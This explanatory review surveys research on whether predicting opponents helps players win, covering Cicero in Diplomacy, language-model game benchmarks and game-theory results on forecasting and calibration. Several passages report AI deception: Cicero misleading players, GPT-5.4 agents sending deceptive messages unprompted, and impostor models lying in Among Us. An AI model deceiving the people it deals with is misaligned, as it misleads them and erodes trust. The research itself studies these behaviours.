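Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, and Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that it relies on strategy more than communication. The win count overstates its advantage, because Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. But it also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers. The difference was largest with Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and smallest with Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

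The researchers also ran 180 games among seven Ciceros, three of which could send messages. The messages were ordinary in some games, filtered to those about game actions in others, and random messages from old games in the rest. The most successful kind gained 0.2 more centres than random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. This is good evidence that the content of messages hardly matters among Ciceros, but Cicero was the hardest player to persuade. A person might respond much more to a well-chosen message than to a random one.

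The evidence suggests that Cicero's advantage came mainly from planning its moves against a forecast of the other players' moves, while talking helped it avoid being left out of alliances. Cicero and the imitation agent made similar forecasts, but Cicero did better because it used its forecasts to plan. Replacing its way of judging positions with one learned only from human games lowered its score by about 6 points against both kinds of opponent, roughly twice the gain from reading messages. Diplodocus-High, the version that won the tournament without talk, scored only 11.3% against six imitation agents that could talk, so silence hurts even a strong tactician when the others talk. These comparisons don't show how much better Cicero would have done with perfect forecasts, which is what TERMS-Bench measures in negotiation.

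Cicero's honesty is disputed. Its developers describe it as largely honest and helpful to the players it talks to, because its messages are based on the orders it plans at the time. The Washington Post called it "adept at negotiation and trickery". Players in Wongkamjan and colleagues' study suspected 14.4% of its messages, twice the rate for messages from people, although it broke commitments less often than people did. Cicero can still mislead players without planning to, because it revises its orders whenever a message arrives and may not tell players about changes that affect promises it made them.

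### Language models and the next position

General language models can also play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that models with higher scores on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, generally played better. Stronger models' attacks and supports also succeeded more often, which depends partly on foreseeing other players' orders. The models often disagreed about their relationships. GPT-4o rated more than 40% of its relationships as less friendly than the other side did, while Llama 4 Maverick rated 40% of its own as friendlier. A model that mistakes another player for an ally is likely to misjudge what that player will do. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) instead uses a player's negotiation tactics to forecast, with simple statistical models, how many supply centres the player will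 gain.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict the effect of other players' orders. It used 33,279 recorded human games in which players did not talk to each other, and asked models to predict the next position from one player's point of view. In one condition, the model was given everyone's orders and only had to apply the rules. In the other, it was given only that player's orders and also had to anticipate those of the other six. The study tested two commercial models, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol, without further training, and trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on 20,000 examples from Diplomacy. The table shows how often each predictor got the whole board right.

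| Predictor | All orders known | Only own orders known | Only own orders known, movement turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1% | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 65.1% | 20.8% | 1.8% |
| Assume that all known orders succeed | 51.1% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Assume that nothing changes | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

On movement turns, where most of the interaction between players happens, no model did better than a rule that assumes the player's own orders succeed and the other players do nothing. Larger models and longer histories helped little.

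The measure is strict, though, because one misplaced unit makes the whole board wrong. A forecaster with an independent 50% chance of predicting each of the other six players correctly would get the whole board right only 1.6% of the time. A score that counts units separately is more informative. On that score, the trained Qwen model got 84.3 out of 100 when given only its own orders, compared with 81.5 for assuming that nothing changes, so it had learned a little about how the others play.

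Some of these errors come from applying the rules. Even when all orders were known, the trained Qwen model got only 31% of movement turns right, and GPT-6-Sol got 10%. Asking models for the other players' orders and having a rules program work out the board would separate errors in predicting orders from errors in applying the rules.

Ni and colleagues also tested whether the models' predictions help a player choose its orders. Without knowing the other players' orders, the models overestimated how often a plan would succeed and were less helpful in choosing between options.

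## Group games in which every player must state predictions

Researchers could read Cicero's forecasts because its planner computed them, but most players leave no such record. In *Communicate-Predict-Act*, Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026) required every player to state forecasts.

In each round of their games, players first exchange a limited number of messages in pairs. Each player then privately predicts what every other player will do, and all players choose their actions at the same time. The forecasters therefore have a stake in the outcome, can learn from earlier rounds, and face opponents who are also predicting their moves.

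The researchers chose five games that range from mostly cooperative to mostly competitive:

- In Coalition, some of the players form a group, which pays only if they agree on how to divide the proceeds.
- Scheduler extends the Battle of the Sexes to more players, whose favourite options differ. Failing to agree is the worst result for all.
- In Tragedy of the Commons, players draw on a shared resource, such as a fishery, that lasts only if they hold back.
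- In Survivor, players have lives and ammunition and try to be the last one standing, which rewards alliances and well-timed betrayal.
- In HUPI (highest unique positive integer), the highest number that nobody else picked wins.

Eight language models played 928 games in groups of two to five, and Shoresh and colleagues rated them on the chess rating scale. GPT-5 came first with 1603, followed by Qwen3-235B (1551), GPT-OSS 120B (1523), Kimi-K2 (1514), GPT-OSS 20B (1488), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (1462), Qwen3-30B (1435) and Mistral Small 24B (1420). The order differed somewhat between types of game. In Scheduler, for example, Qwen3-235B was more than 100 points ahead of GPT-5.

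### What went with winning

The researchers tested how well different kinds of information indicate which of two players did better. They used the AUC (area under the curve), which was also used for the forecasts of whether a negotiator would accept an offer. Here it is the chance that the statistical model gives the first-named player better odds in a comparison that player won than in one that player lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

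| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| One rating per player | 0.67 |
| Ratings adjusted for each game | 0.69 |
| Seven measures of behaviour in the match | 0.75 |
| The same measures, weighted separately for each game | 0.82 |
| The same again, plus the player's identity | 0.84 |

Two of the seven measures come from the predictions: how accurately a player predicted the others, and how accurately the others predicted that player. A language model scored four more: how much a player influenced others through talk, how easily others influenced the player, how far ahead the player planned, and how well the player learned from earlier rounds. The last measure, assertiveness, is how much a player's actions harmed the others.

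In the version with one set of weights for all games, influencing others and being predictable counted most, followed by learning and assertiveness. Planning and accuracy in predicting others counted least. Players who were easily influenced tended to do worse.

This is the most discouraging result so far for measuring strategic skill by scoring predictions. Players had to predict the moves of real opponents, but the accuracy of their predictions was only weakly related to how well they did in the game.

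### Why being predictable can pay

Suppose Anna and Ben play a small version of Scheduler with three days to choose from. Anna gets 3 points for Monday, 2 for Tuesday and 1 for Wednesday, while Ben gets 1, 3 and 2. If they choose different days, both get nothing. Anna announces that she will choose Monday, and Ben knows that she otherwise chooses Tuesday.

If Anna keeps to her announcement 90% of the time, Ben expects 0.9 points from Monday and 0.3 from Tuesday, so he chooses Monday and Anna averages 2.7 points. If she keeps to it only 70% of the time, Ben expects 0.7 from Monday and 0.9 from Tuesday, so he chooses Tuesday and Anna averages 0.6. She does better when Ben can rely on her, even though he then gives up his favourite day. A Diplomacy player who needs an ally's support also gains when the ally can rely on them.

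HUPI rewards players for being hard to predict. If the highest permitted number is 10 and everyone expects Anna to pick 9, someone can beat her by picking 10 or cancel her number by also picking 9. A single weight for predictability therefore averages over games in which being predictable should help and games in which it should hurt.

Predictability also depends on who is doing the predicting. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) tested programs in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Programs trained with one method averaged 23.9 of 25 points when paired with themselves, but 3.1 when paired with programs from separate training runs of the same method. Their hints followed conventions that only their own copies shared, much as DORA's orders did in Diplomacy. A program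 trained to respond to several conventions scored 24.1 with either kind of partner.

In games where players can talk, a player can become predictable by announcing a plan and keeping to it, but language models often don't do what they say. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put copies of GPT-5.4 into a resource-gathering simulation, with prompts that didn't mention deception. When the agents' goals were fully aligned, 28.65% of their messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% when they competed, so a listener who believed every message would often predict wrongly.

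*When Agents Lie*, a separate study by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, recorded each agent's private intention, public announcement and final action. Recording private intentions in Communicate-Predict-Act too would show whether an unpredictable player had lied or changed its mind.

### How much the correlations can bear

Shoresh and colleagues suggest that it may be better to talk, influence events and adapt than to overthink. Their evidence is correlational, though, and several features of the analysis could make good prediction look less useful than it is.

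The analysis compares two players in a match by which one scored higher. When Anna is 90% reliable, Ben's correct forecast raises his own expected points from 0.3 to 0.9, and Anna's from 0.2 to 2.7. He gains by predicting well, but the comparison counts him as the weaker player. This method can hardly detect a skill that helps everyone in the match. For their ratings, the researchers also compared players who had faced identical opponents in separate matches. That comparison would be a fairer test of prediction.

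**The two prediction measures overlap.** In a two-player game, Ben's accuracy in predicting Anna is, by definition, Anna's predictability. So the better predictor is always the less predictable player, and rewarding predictability penalises good prediction. Only the larger groups can separate the two measures, and even there each pair's predictions of each other count towards both. Influencing others and being easily influenced overlap in the same way.

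**Sensible play may be easier to predict.** If blunders are harder to predict than good moves in this game, as they are in chess, weak models would be both unpredictable and unsuccessful, even if being unpredictable did them no harm. The researchers tested each set of weights on models left out when fitting it, so the statistical model can't simply have memorised which models were strong. But this doesn't remove the effect of competence on both predictability and success.

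Some measures contain part of the result. In Tragedy of the Commons, assertiveness is the share of the resource that a player takes, which largely determines that player's score in the round. When the weights could vary, assertiveness mattered in every game, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. Some of the rise from 0.75 to 0.82 may therefore come from assertiveness restating the score. The ratings use nothing from the match itself, so they don't have this advantage.

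The accuracy scores also differ by game, because predicting a number in HUPI is a different task from predicting whom a player will attack. A ten-point gap may be large in one game and trivial in another, which weakens any measure that uses a single weight for all games. But this can't explain why accuracy counted for so little, because predictability uses the same scores in reverse and ranked near the top.

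GPT-5 mini assigned the influence scores by reading each conversation along with the players' later reasoning and rating the conversation's effect from 0 to 3. When a second language model repeated the ratings of influence, planning and learning, the two models agreed exactly on 54% of 25,847 scores but differed by two or three points on 19%. Such noise tends to shrink a measure's weight, so planning may matter more than it seems to. Influence ranked first despite the noise. However, a model that reads a player's reasoning may give credit for influence when the player merely mentions a conversation, and the researchers have not yet checked the scores against human ratings.

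Finally, all eight models may have been about equally good at predicting, in which case accuracy could not have distinguished between them. *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* found that leading models predicted people's moves in simple social games about as accurately as people did. Unlike people, the models did not improve with repetition, because they missed the statistical patterns in the players' behaviour.

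### The missing experiment

In one experiment, Shoresh and colleagues repeated the games without the communication stage, and the differences between the models shrank considerably. This is good evidence that communication matters in these games, and it fits the high weight on influence.

The researchers did not repeat the games without the prediction stage, so the study can't show whether stating predictions improved anyone's play or changed how the models played, as it has in other experiments. They also did not vary the quality of the predictions, as the negotiation researchers did when they replaced a model's beliefs with random or true ones. Letting some players see the others' actual choices before moving would show how much a perfect forecast helps in each game. If those players gained a lot in Scheduler and Survivor, the low weight on accuracy would reflect the models' forecasts,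 or their use of them, more than the value of foresight.

### Beliefs about hidden roles in Among Us

The same thesis by Mirakhor includes AmongUs-X, a benchmark in which accurate beliefs do correlate with winning. It uses a text version of the video game Among Us. Most players are crewmates, who try to finish tasks around a spaceship. One or two are impostors, who know each other's identity and secretly kill crewmates. When someone finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players discuss what they saw and can vote to eject a suspect. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win once they equal the surviving crewmates in number or if time runs out.

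At every meeting, each player states the probability that each other player is an impostor, once before anyone speaks and again just before the vote. Players predict hidden roles instead of next moves, and the correct answers are available from the simulator for scoring. The benchmark scores these probabilities by their average squared error, much like the Brier score.

Mirakhor tested 21 models from seven families in 8,718 games. In 1,920 of them, copies of one model played every role. The table compares the crewmates' error in these games with a baseline, which is the error of a player who ignores all evidence and gives everyone the same probability of being an impostor, based on the number of impostors at the start.

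| Players | Crew wins | Models' average error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 93.5% | 0.129 | 0.188 |
| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 92.3% | 0.117 | 0.160 |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 45.6% | 0.251 | 0.240 |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 65.2% | 0.224 | 0.222 |

With one impostor, the models clearly learned something from the evidence, but with two, their beliefs were on average no better than a baseline that ignores it. This suggests a different reading from that of Mirakhor, who describes the crew's detection as only modestly worse with two impostors and attributes the drop in wins to impostors covering for each other.

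In the other 6,798 games, one model played the crew and another played the impostors. Across the 20 models, the correlation between a model's win rate as crew and the accuracy of its beliefs was 0.81. Win rate had a similar correlation, 0.83, with how strongly the crew agreed on whom to eject. The true link with accuracy may be weaker, because the models played only 74 of the 380 possible pairings. A crew that happened to face clumsy impostors would both identify them more easily and win more often. Under two rating systems that account for the opponent's strength, the correlation with accuracy fell to 0.44 and 0.48.

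Accuracy probably looks more useful here than in Communicate-Predict-Act for two reasons. A crewmate who knows who the impostor is also knows how to vote, which leaves little room for a gap between literal and functional theory of mind. The whole crew also wins or loses together, so a player's good forecast doesn't count against them. The figures aren't comparable, though, because Mirakhor correlated averages over many games, which removes most of the luck, while Shoresh and colleagues tried to explain individual matches.

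An impostor's win rate is weak evidence of its skill at misleading others. Mirakhor measured deception as the drop in the crew's suspicion of an impostor between the start and end of a meeting. This measure had a correlation of 0.22 with the impostors' win rate, which could be chance, compared with 0.47 for a score combining kills and survival. When models played copies of themselves, all 21 ended meetings under more suspicion than before, by 0.5 to 17 percentage points on average. An earlier study, *Among Us* (2025), rated models with a "Deception Elo", but Mirakhor's results suggest that ratings based on wins alone can't measure deception, because an impostor can also win by killing quickly and keeping quiet. Milkowski's *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar result from 1,100 games, in which models mostly equivocated instead of lying outright,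 and this rarely helped them win.

The finding that no model can deceive is less certain. The simulator checks players' claims about where they were and marks false ones for the listeners, so an impostor's false alibi is hard to sustain. The measure also includes the effect of everything the other players say, so a skilled liar might slow the rise in suspicion and still get a negative score.

Mirakhor also argues that the stated beliefs can be trusted because, in games between different models, the probabilities were on average within about 0.02 of the observed frequencies. But only 2% to 6% of these forecasts concerned an actual impostor, so a player who always answered zero would have looked nearly as well calibrated. Impostors make up 20% to 40% of a crewmate's fellow players at the start of a game. When models played copies of themselves, 29% of the forecasts concerned an actual impostor,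 and the average gap between probability and frequency ranged from 0.02 to 0.18 depending on the model.

### Winning because others fail

Results in group games can also reflect other players' mistakes. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses a competition with 944 agents from 76 teams, which included Secret Mafia, a six-player game of hidden roles. In the final stage, the top-ranked agent in the division for small models made an invalid move in only 4 of its 130 games, but another player did so in 129 of them. An opponent's error ended 61 of the games. Secret Mafia games that ended this way lasted under three turns on average, compared with the usual eight to twelve, so players had little time to read one another. The organisers conclude that the division's ranking mostly rewarded surviving other agents' errors.

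Scoring predictions doesn't entirely avoid the problem. In the competition's three-player prisoner's dilemma, the software replaced every invalid reply with "cooperate". If a player meant to defect but mistyped the move, a correct forecast of that intention would have counted as wrong.

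## Opponents that adapt, and players changed by being asked to predict

Players in Communicate-Predict-Act predicted each other's moves at the same time, and they had to state each prediction just before they moved. Both conditions can distort a prediction score, because opponents who adapt may be impossible to predict well, however skilled the predictor is, and players who have to state a prediction may play differently because of it.

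### Two players who can't both be right

No forecasting rule works against every opponent. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, gives a short proof for a game with two moves, such as heads and tails. For any rule that turns the history of play into a probability of heads, one possible opponent plays heads whenever the rule gives heads 50% or less, and tails otherwise. Against this opponent, the forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in every round. Few real opponents would know the rule well enough to do this, but the proof shows that a prediction score always depends on which opponents the test includes.

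Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) showed that prediction can also fail when nobody sets out to be unpredictable. Their example is matching pennies, in which Anna and Ben choose heads or tails at the same time. Anna wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. If the loser pays the winner a dollar, in equilibrium both choose at random, and each can correctly predict that the other will play heads half the time. Foster and Young replaced the dollar with prizes that depend on the outcome, such as an ice cream or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

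Suppose Ben gets 2 when he wins, −1 when both coins show heads and −2 when both show tails. If he thinks Anna will play heads with probability p, heads earns him 2 − 3p on average and tails earns him 4p − 2. The two are equal when p is 4/7, or about 57.1%. A perfectly rational Ben therefore always plays heads if his forecast is 57% and always plays tails if it is 58%.

Now suppose that both players forecast well. If Ben's forecast makes one side even slightly better, he plays it for certain. Anna foresees this and plays the same side to match him. But Ben foresees her choice too, so he should play the other side. Therefore, if both players forecast well, at least one of them must be choosing at random.

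Ben chooses at random only if his forecast is exactly 4/7. Ten rounds can unfold in 4¹⁰ ways, so any forecasting rule he uses can produce at most about a million different forecasts for the eleventh round. The 4/7 threshold depends on his tastes and could have fallen anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance that it equals one of those forecasts is zero. The same is true of Anna, and in every round at least one of them forecasts badly.

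This argument covers players who care only about the current round, and Foster and Young's theorem extends it to players who also care about the future. They prove that if both players forecast well for long enough, neither can expect to win much, so both must choose at random for many rounds in a row. Choosing at random again requires an exact balance that almost no payoffs produce.

The theorem applies to two-player games that are close to zero-sum and whose equilibria all require both players to randomise over all their moves. It assumes that the players optimise perfectly, learn only from each other's moves and are uncertain about each other's payoffs. Under these conditions, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other. In the published version, Foster and Young describe the prediction errors as substantial "a positive fraction of the time".

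The theorem rules out errors that shrink to zero, but a score can still rank players, because one can forecast much better than another. Onlookers may also see regularities that the players can't use. In fictitious play, for example, each player assumes that the other will choose each move as often as in the past, and plays the best response. When both players use this method in matching pennies, the overall frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium, although neither player learns to predict the other's next move.

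The theorem also doesn't cover players who respond less sharply to payoffs. Suppose Ben follows the quantal response model with a λ of 1. He plays heads 50.2% of the time if he thinks Anna has a 57% chance of playing heads, and 48.5% of the time if he thinks she has a 58% chance. Anna can therefore be slightly wrong about Ben's forecast and still predict him closely. If Ben were perfectly rational, the same difference in his forecast would switch him from always playing heads to always playing tails. Quantal response describes people better than perfect rationality does, so people may be easier to predict than perfectly rational players.

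### An opponent that nobody had considered

Nachbar's main result concerns players who know each other's payoffs but not strategies. Each player begins with beliefs about which strategies the opponent might use and updates them after every round, as the Bayesian poker programs do. Ideally, these beliefs would cover the strategy the opponent actually plays.

In one of Nachbar's examples, two people play matching pennies, and each believes the other will either always play heads, always play tails or choose at random every time. Each player could learn to predict any of these strategies. But the best response to these beliefs is to watch one round and then exploit what the opponent seems to be doing, and neither player has considered that the other might do this.

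Suppose both start with heads. Ben now thinks Anna may always play heads, so he switches to tails. Anna thinks the same about Ben and stays with heads to match him. From the second round on, Ben plays only tails and wins every time. Anna has seen him play both sides, which rules out "always heads" and "always tails", so she concludes that he is choosing at random. She forecasts 50% in every round and sees no reason to change her move, although an onlooker would notice the pattern.

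Longer lists of strategies don't solve the problem. As long as the list is what Nachbar calls neutral, the best response to it is more complicated than any strategy on it. A neutral list treats both players and all moves alike, doesn't depend on the payoffs, includes simple variations of every strategy on it and allows strategies that don't randomise. As Nachbar (1997) puts it, players with such beliefs each choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. The result holds for matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the Battle of the Sexes however patient the players are, and for many other games if they are impatient enough. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises it.

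Nachbar argues only that cautious beliefs can't guarantee successful prediction, not that prediction usually fails. Kalai and Lehrer had already shown that players learn to predict if they give even a small probability to the strategy their opponent is actually using. A forecaster who has considered more strategies than the opponent can use can therefore do well, which helps explain why Greenberg could beat so many simpler programs at rock-paper-scissors. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that players only need to be able to learn the strategies that rational opponents would choose, and shows that this is possible in many games, including coordination games, where players gain by making the same choice.

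### Calibration without foresight

If an opponent can't be predicted accurately in every round, a scorer might instead check whether the forecasts are right on average. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the opponent plays heads in 70% of the rounds for which the forecast was a 70% chance of heads. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the opponent can achieve calibration against any opponent.

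The forecaster has to randomise. An opponent who knows a fixed forecasting rule can play heads whenever the forecast chance of heads is 50% or less, and tails otherwise. Drawing each forecast at random prevents this, because the opponent may know how likely each forecast is but not which one the forecaster will draw.

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart 2022) gives a short proof that a single way of forecasting works against every opponent. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could announce the true probability each round, rounded to one of a few values. The minimax theorem, a basic result about finite games, implies that if a player has a good enough reply to each opposing strategy, some randomised strategy does at least as well against all of them. The proof shows that such a forecasting method exists but doesn't construct one, which other researchers have done.

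Hart's proof guarantees an average error of at most 1/N after N³ rounds. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10 percentage points takes 1,000 rounds, and 5 points takes 8,000. For a match of 100 rounds, the proof guarantees only that the error is at most 25 points, so it gives little assurance of calibration in short matches against a hostile opponent.

Calibration can be much easier against ordinary opponents. The table adapts an example from *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) to an opponent who alternates between heads and tails. The Brier score counts only the error in the probability of heads. I added the winnings of a player who tries to match the opponent's coin for a dollar a round.

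| Forecaster | Forecast of heads when heads comes | Forecast of heads when tails comes | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score | Winnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the pattern | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Always says 50% and plays heads | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $0 |
| Sees the pattern but is too cautious | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | $1 |

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often heads came up when that forecast was made. The refinement score measures how much the outcomes vary among rounds with the same forecast, and the two add up to the Brier score. Foster and Hart argue that expertise lies in refinement, the ability to tell different situations apart, so they recommend testing experts by the Brier score. The cautious forecaster wins every round despite being the only one of the three who is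 badly calibrated.

Poor calibration is also easy to correct. Foster and Hart replace each forecast with the fraction of times the event has happened so far when the forecaster gave that number. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration score, whatever the opponent does. The correction can't supply refinement. Against an opponent who chooses moves by tossing a fair coin, nobody can get a long-run Brier score below 0.25.

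*Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass even countably many calibration tests at once, as long as the forecaster knows the tests in advance. Comparing forecasters is more promising. According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), earlier researchers designed a test for two experts, one who knows the true process and one who doesn't. The test identifies the informed expert unless the uninformed one gives nearly the same forecasts. Researchers could apply this by having several predictors forecast the same match, but at least one of them must understand the opponent.

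Forecasters who know the truth can also pass a calibration test without reporting it faithfully. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert who gains from influencing a decision-maker and may do better by misreporting than by forecasting honestly, while still passing the test. Keeping forecasts private, as Communicate-Predict-Act does, removes this motive to misreport.

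### Opponents who supply false evidence

An opponent may also want the forecaster to learn something false. A defender can find out what an attacker values by trying different patrols and watching where the attacker strikes. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how the attacker can mislead the defender about those values.

In their example, one guard protects targets A and B, and the defender loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at A and 1 at B, and a failed attack is worth nothing. A defender who knows this guards A 75% of the time and B 25%, so attacking either target is worth 0.75 to the attacker on average. The usual assumption is that the attacker then picks the target the defender would prefer, which is A, so the defender loses 0.25 on average.

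If the attacker instead always acts as if success at A were worth only 1, the defender learns to guard each target half the time. The attacker then strikes A and gets 1.5, and relying on the model's predictions doubles the defender's loss to 0.5. Every attack fits the model, so the defender can't tell this attacker from one who really values the targets equally.

Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker can always do best by leading the defender to the patrol with the best worst-case result for the defender. The defender could have computed that patrol without knowing anything about the attacker, so it gains nothing by learning. The proof assumes that the attacker can imitate any type of attacker and does so permanently, and that the defender always plays the best patrol against the type it has learned. It also leaves out what the attacker gives up while the defender is learning. In a short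 match, that loss could outweigh the gain, so this kind of deception may not appear in experiments with few rounds.

The defender can respond by not following the learned model exactly. If the defender guards B 49% of the time instead of 50%, an attacker who keeps pretending has to strike B and gets about 0.5, less than the 0.75 from behaving honestly. Gan and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds the best policy of this kind when the defender can list the possible types of attacker. In simulations with randomly generated attackers, a defender who ignored manipulation lost little. The defender lost a lot when attackers could also pretend that their gains were exactly the defender's losses, but the best policy recovered most of that loss.

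### Players who have to state a forecast

Economists have studied for decades whether asking people for their expectations changes how they play, and the results conflict. Croson (2000) used a public goods game, in which players can keep their money or put some of it into a fund that benefits everyone. Players who had to state what they expected others to contribute gave less. Wilcox and Feltovich ran a similar experiment in *Thinking Like a Game Theorist* and did not find this effect. They considered several small differences between the experiments, but none fully explained the conflict.

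In *Stated Beliefs versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2009) designed an experiment to find out when asking players for predictions affects how they play. In each round, one player chose up or down and the other chose left or right. Up paid the first player $3.80 if the other chose left, and down paid 20 cents if the other chose right. Otherwise the first player got nothing and the second got 20 cents. Up is therefore better for the first player if the chance of left is above 5%, but a second player who expects up will choose right.

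Pairs of students played 36 rounds with the same partner under one of three conditions:

- In 40 pairs, nobody had to make a prediction.
- In 46 pairs, players guessed the partner's next move and received nothing for being right.
- In 46 pairs, players gave the probability of each move, and a scoring rule paid them up to 10 cents a round for accuracy.

Predicting changed play only when the scoring rule was used, and then only in the early rounds and among players who could win $3.80. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that the large prize attracts people to the move "up" almost automatically, and that working out a probability makes them think more about what their partner will do. With experience, players may learn to do this anyway. Predicting should change little when a player's first impulse and careful thought lead to the same move.

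This could explain some of the conflicting results. In a 2008 draft of the same study, Rutström and Wilcox list five earlier studies that found effects and three that found none, including those by Nyarko and Schotter and by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker. They warn that some experiments may have been too small to detect an effect. To avoid this, they simulated their own experiment beforehand and concluded that 40 pairs per condition would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between two standard models of learning, though a smaller effect could still have gone unnoticed.

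Stated predictions may also differ from the beliefs that guide a player's choices. Rutström and Wilcox found that beliefs estimated from the partner's past moves could predict a player's choices better than the beliefs the player stated. Wolff and Folli (2024) tested whether uncertainty causes such inconsistencies. In their model, players sample a belief from a range of possibilities, so an uncertain player may state one belief and then act on another. When the researchers made players more uncertain, the players' choices contradicted their stated beliefs more often. Some of the gap between people's predictions and moves may therefore come from unstable beliefs rather than difficulty choosing a reply. Schotter and Trevino (2013) still conclude in their research survey, *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, that the beliefs people state in experiments are meaningful.

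Having to predict can also change how language models play, sometimes by a lot. In the repeated games described earlier, predicting first helped GPT-4 and Mixtral but badly hurt Qwen2.5-32B against one opponent. Rutström and Wilcox found that asking people for a simple unpaid guess did not affect their play. A language model's written prediction becomes part of the text from which it produces its move, so even a simple question may affect a model more than a person.

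### Protecting the measurement

Researchers have four main ways to reduce these problems, but each gives up something.

| Method | Does the opponent react to the predictor? | Does the predictor learn from its own moves? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from frozen transcripts | No | No |
| Playing against a program | Only as its rules allow | Yes |
| Asking a separate copy of the player | Yes, to the player | The player does, and the copy sees the same history |
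| Paying for accuracy | Yes | Yes |

With **frozen transcripts**, asking for predictions can't change how people play, because the game is already over. But as in the chess research, nobody in the transcript is trying to outwit the predictor, and the predictor can't test an idea by making a move and watching the reply. This method suits comparisons in which researchers change one detail, as in the negotiation experiments on projection. It can't show how well someone predicts an opponent who is adapting to them.

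**Programmed opponents** let the predictor play and learn, and researchers know the exact probability of every move. They can calculate the noise ceiling and score forecasts against the true probabilities instead of a single outcome. An opponent with a fixed strategy, like most of the weak poker programs, doesn't react to the predictor. One that learns from the predictor's moves restores some of the difficulty of predicting an adaptive opponent, but only in ways its designer anticipated. Because no rule predicts every opponent, the choice of programs also determines who scores well. Using programs the predictor has never encountered, and keeping some out of any training, makes it harder to succeed by recognising a familiar strategy.

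For language models, the best option is to ask a separate copy of the player for the prediction in its own query, as researchers did in the matrix games. This preserves the opponent's reactions and the player's chance to learn, but the copy may make a forecast that the player never made. The timing of the question also matters, and Mixtral predicted more accurately when asked after it had produced its move. A low score also doesn't show whether the player would have predicted better if it had to act on the forecast.

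Researchers can't copy a person and question the copy, but they can ask someone else to watch and predict. That measures the observer's foresight, and the observer might notice things the player missed. Researchers can also estimate the player's beliefs from the partner's past moves, as Rutström and Wilcox did. This doesn't interfere with play, but it can't test the player's foresight independently, because the forecast comes from the researcher's learning model.

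**Payment for accuracy** leaves the opponent and the feedback in place and gives players a reason to take the forecast seriously. It was also the only condition in which Rutström and Wilcox found that predicting changed play. Their payments for accuracy were tiny compared with the game's payoffs. If the chance that the opponent plays left is 20%, I calculate that forecasting 0% lowers a player's expected accuracy payment by 0.4 cents, while choosing down instead of up costs 60 cents on average. Players therefore had little financial reason to work out an exact probability. Larger payments would create a different problem, because a player who chooses up could insure against losing the gamble by forecasting that the opponent will play right.

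Whichever method they choose, researchers can have some pairs play without predictions and compare their moves and results with the rest. Communicate-Predict-Act lacks this comparison, which requires only extra matches. Researchers should analyze early rounds and each role separately, because averaging over all 36 rounds and both players could have hidden the effect that Rutström and Wilcox found.
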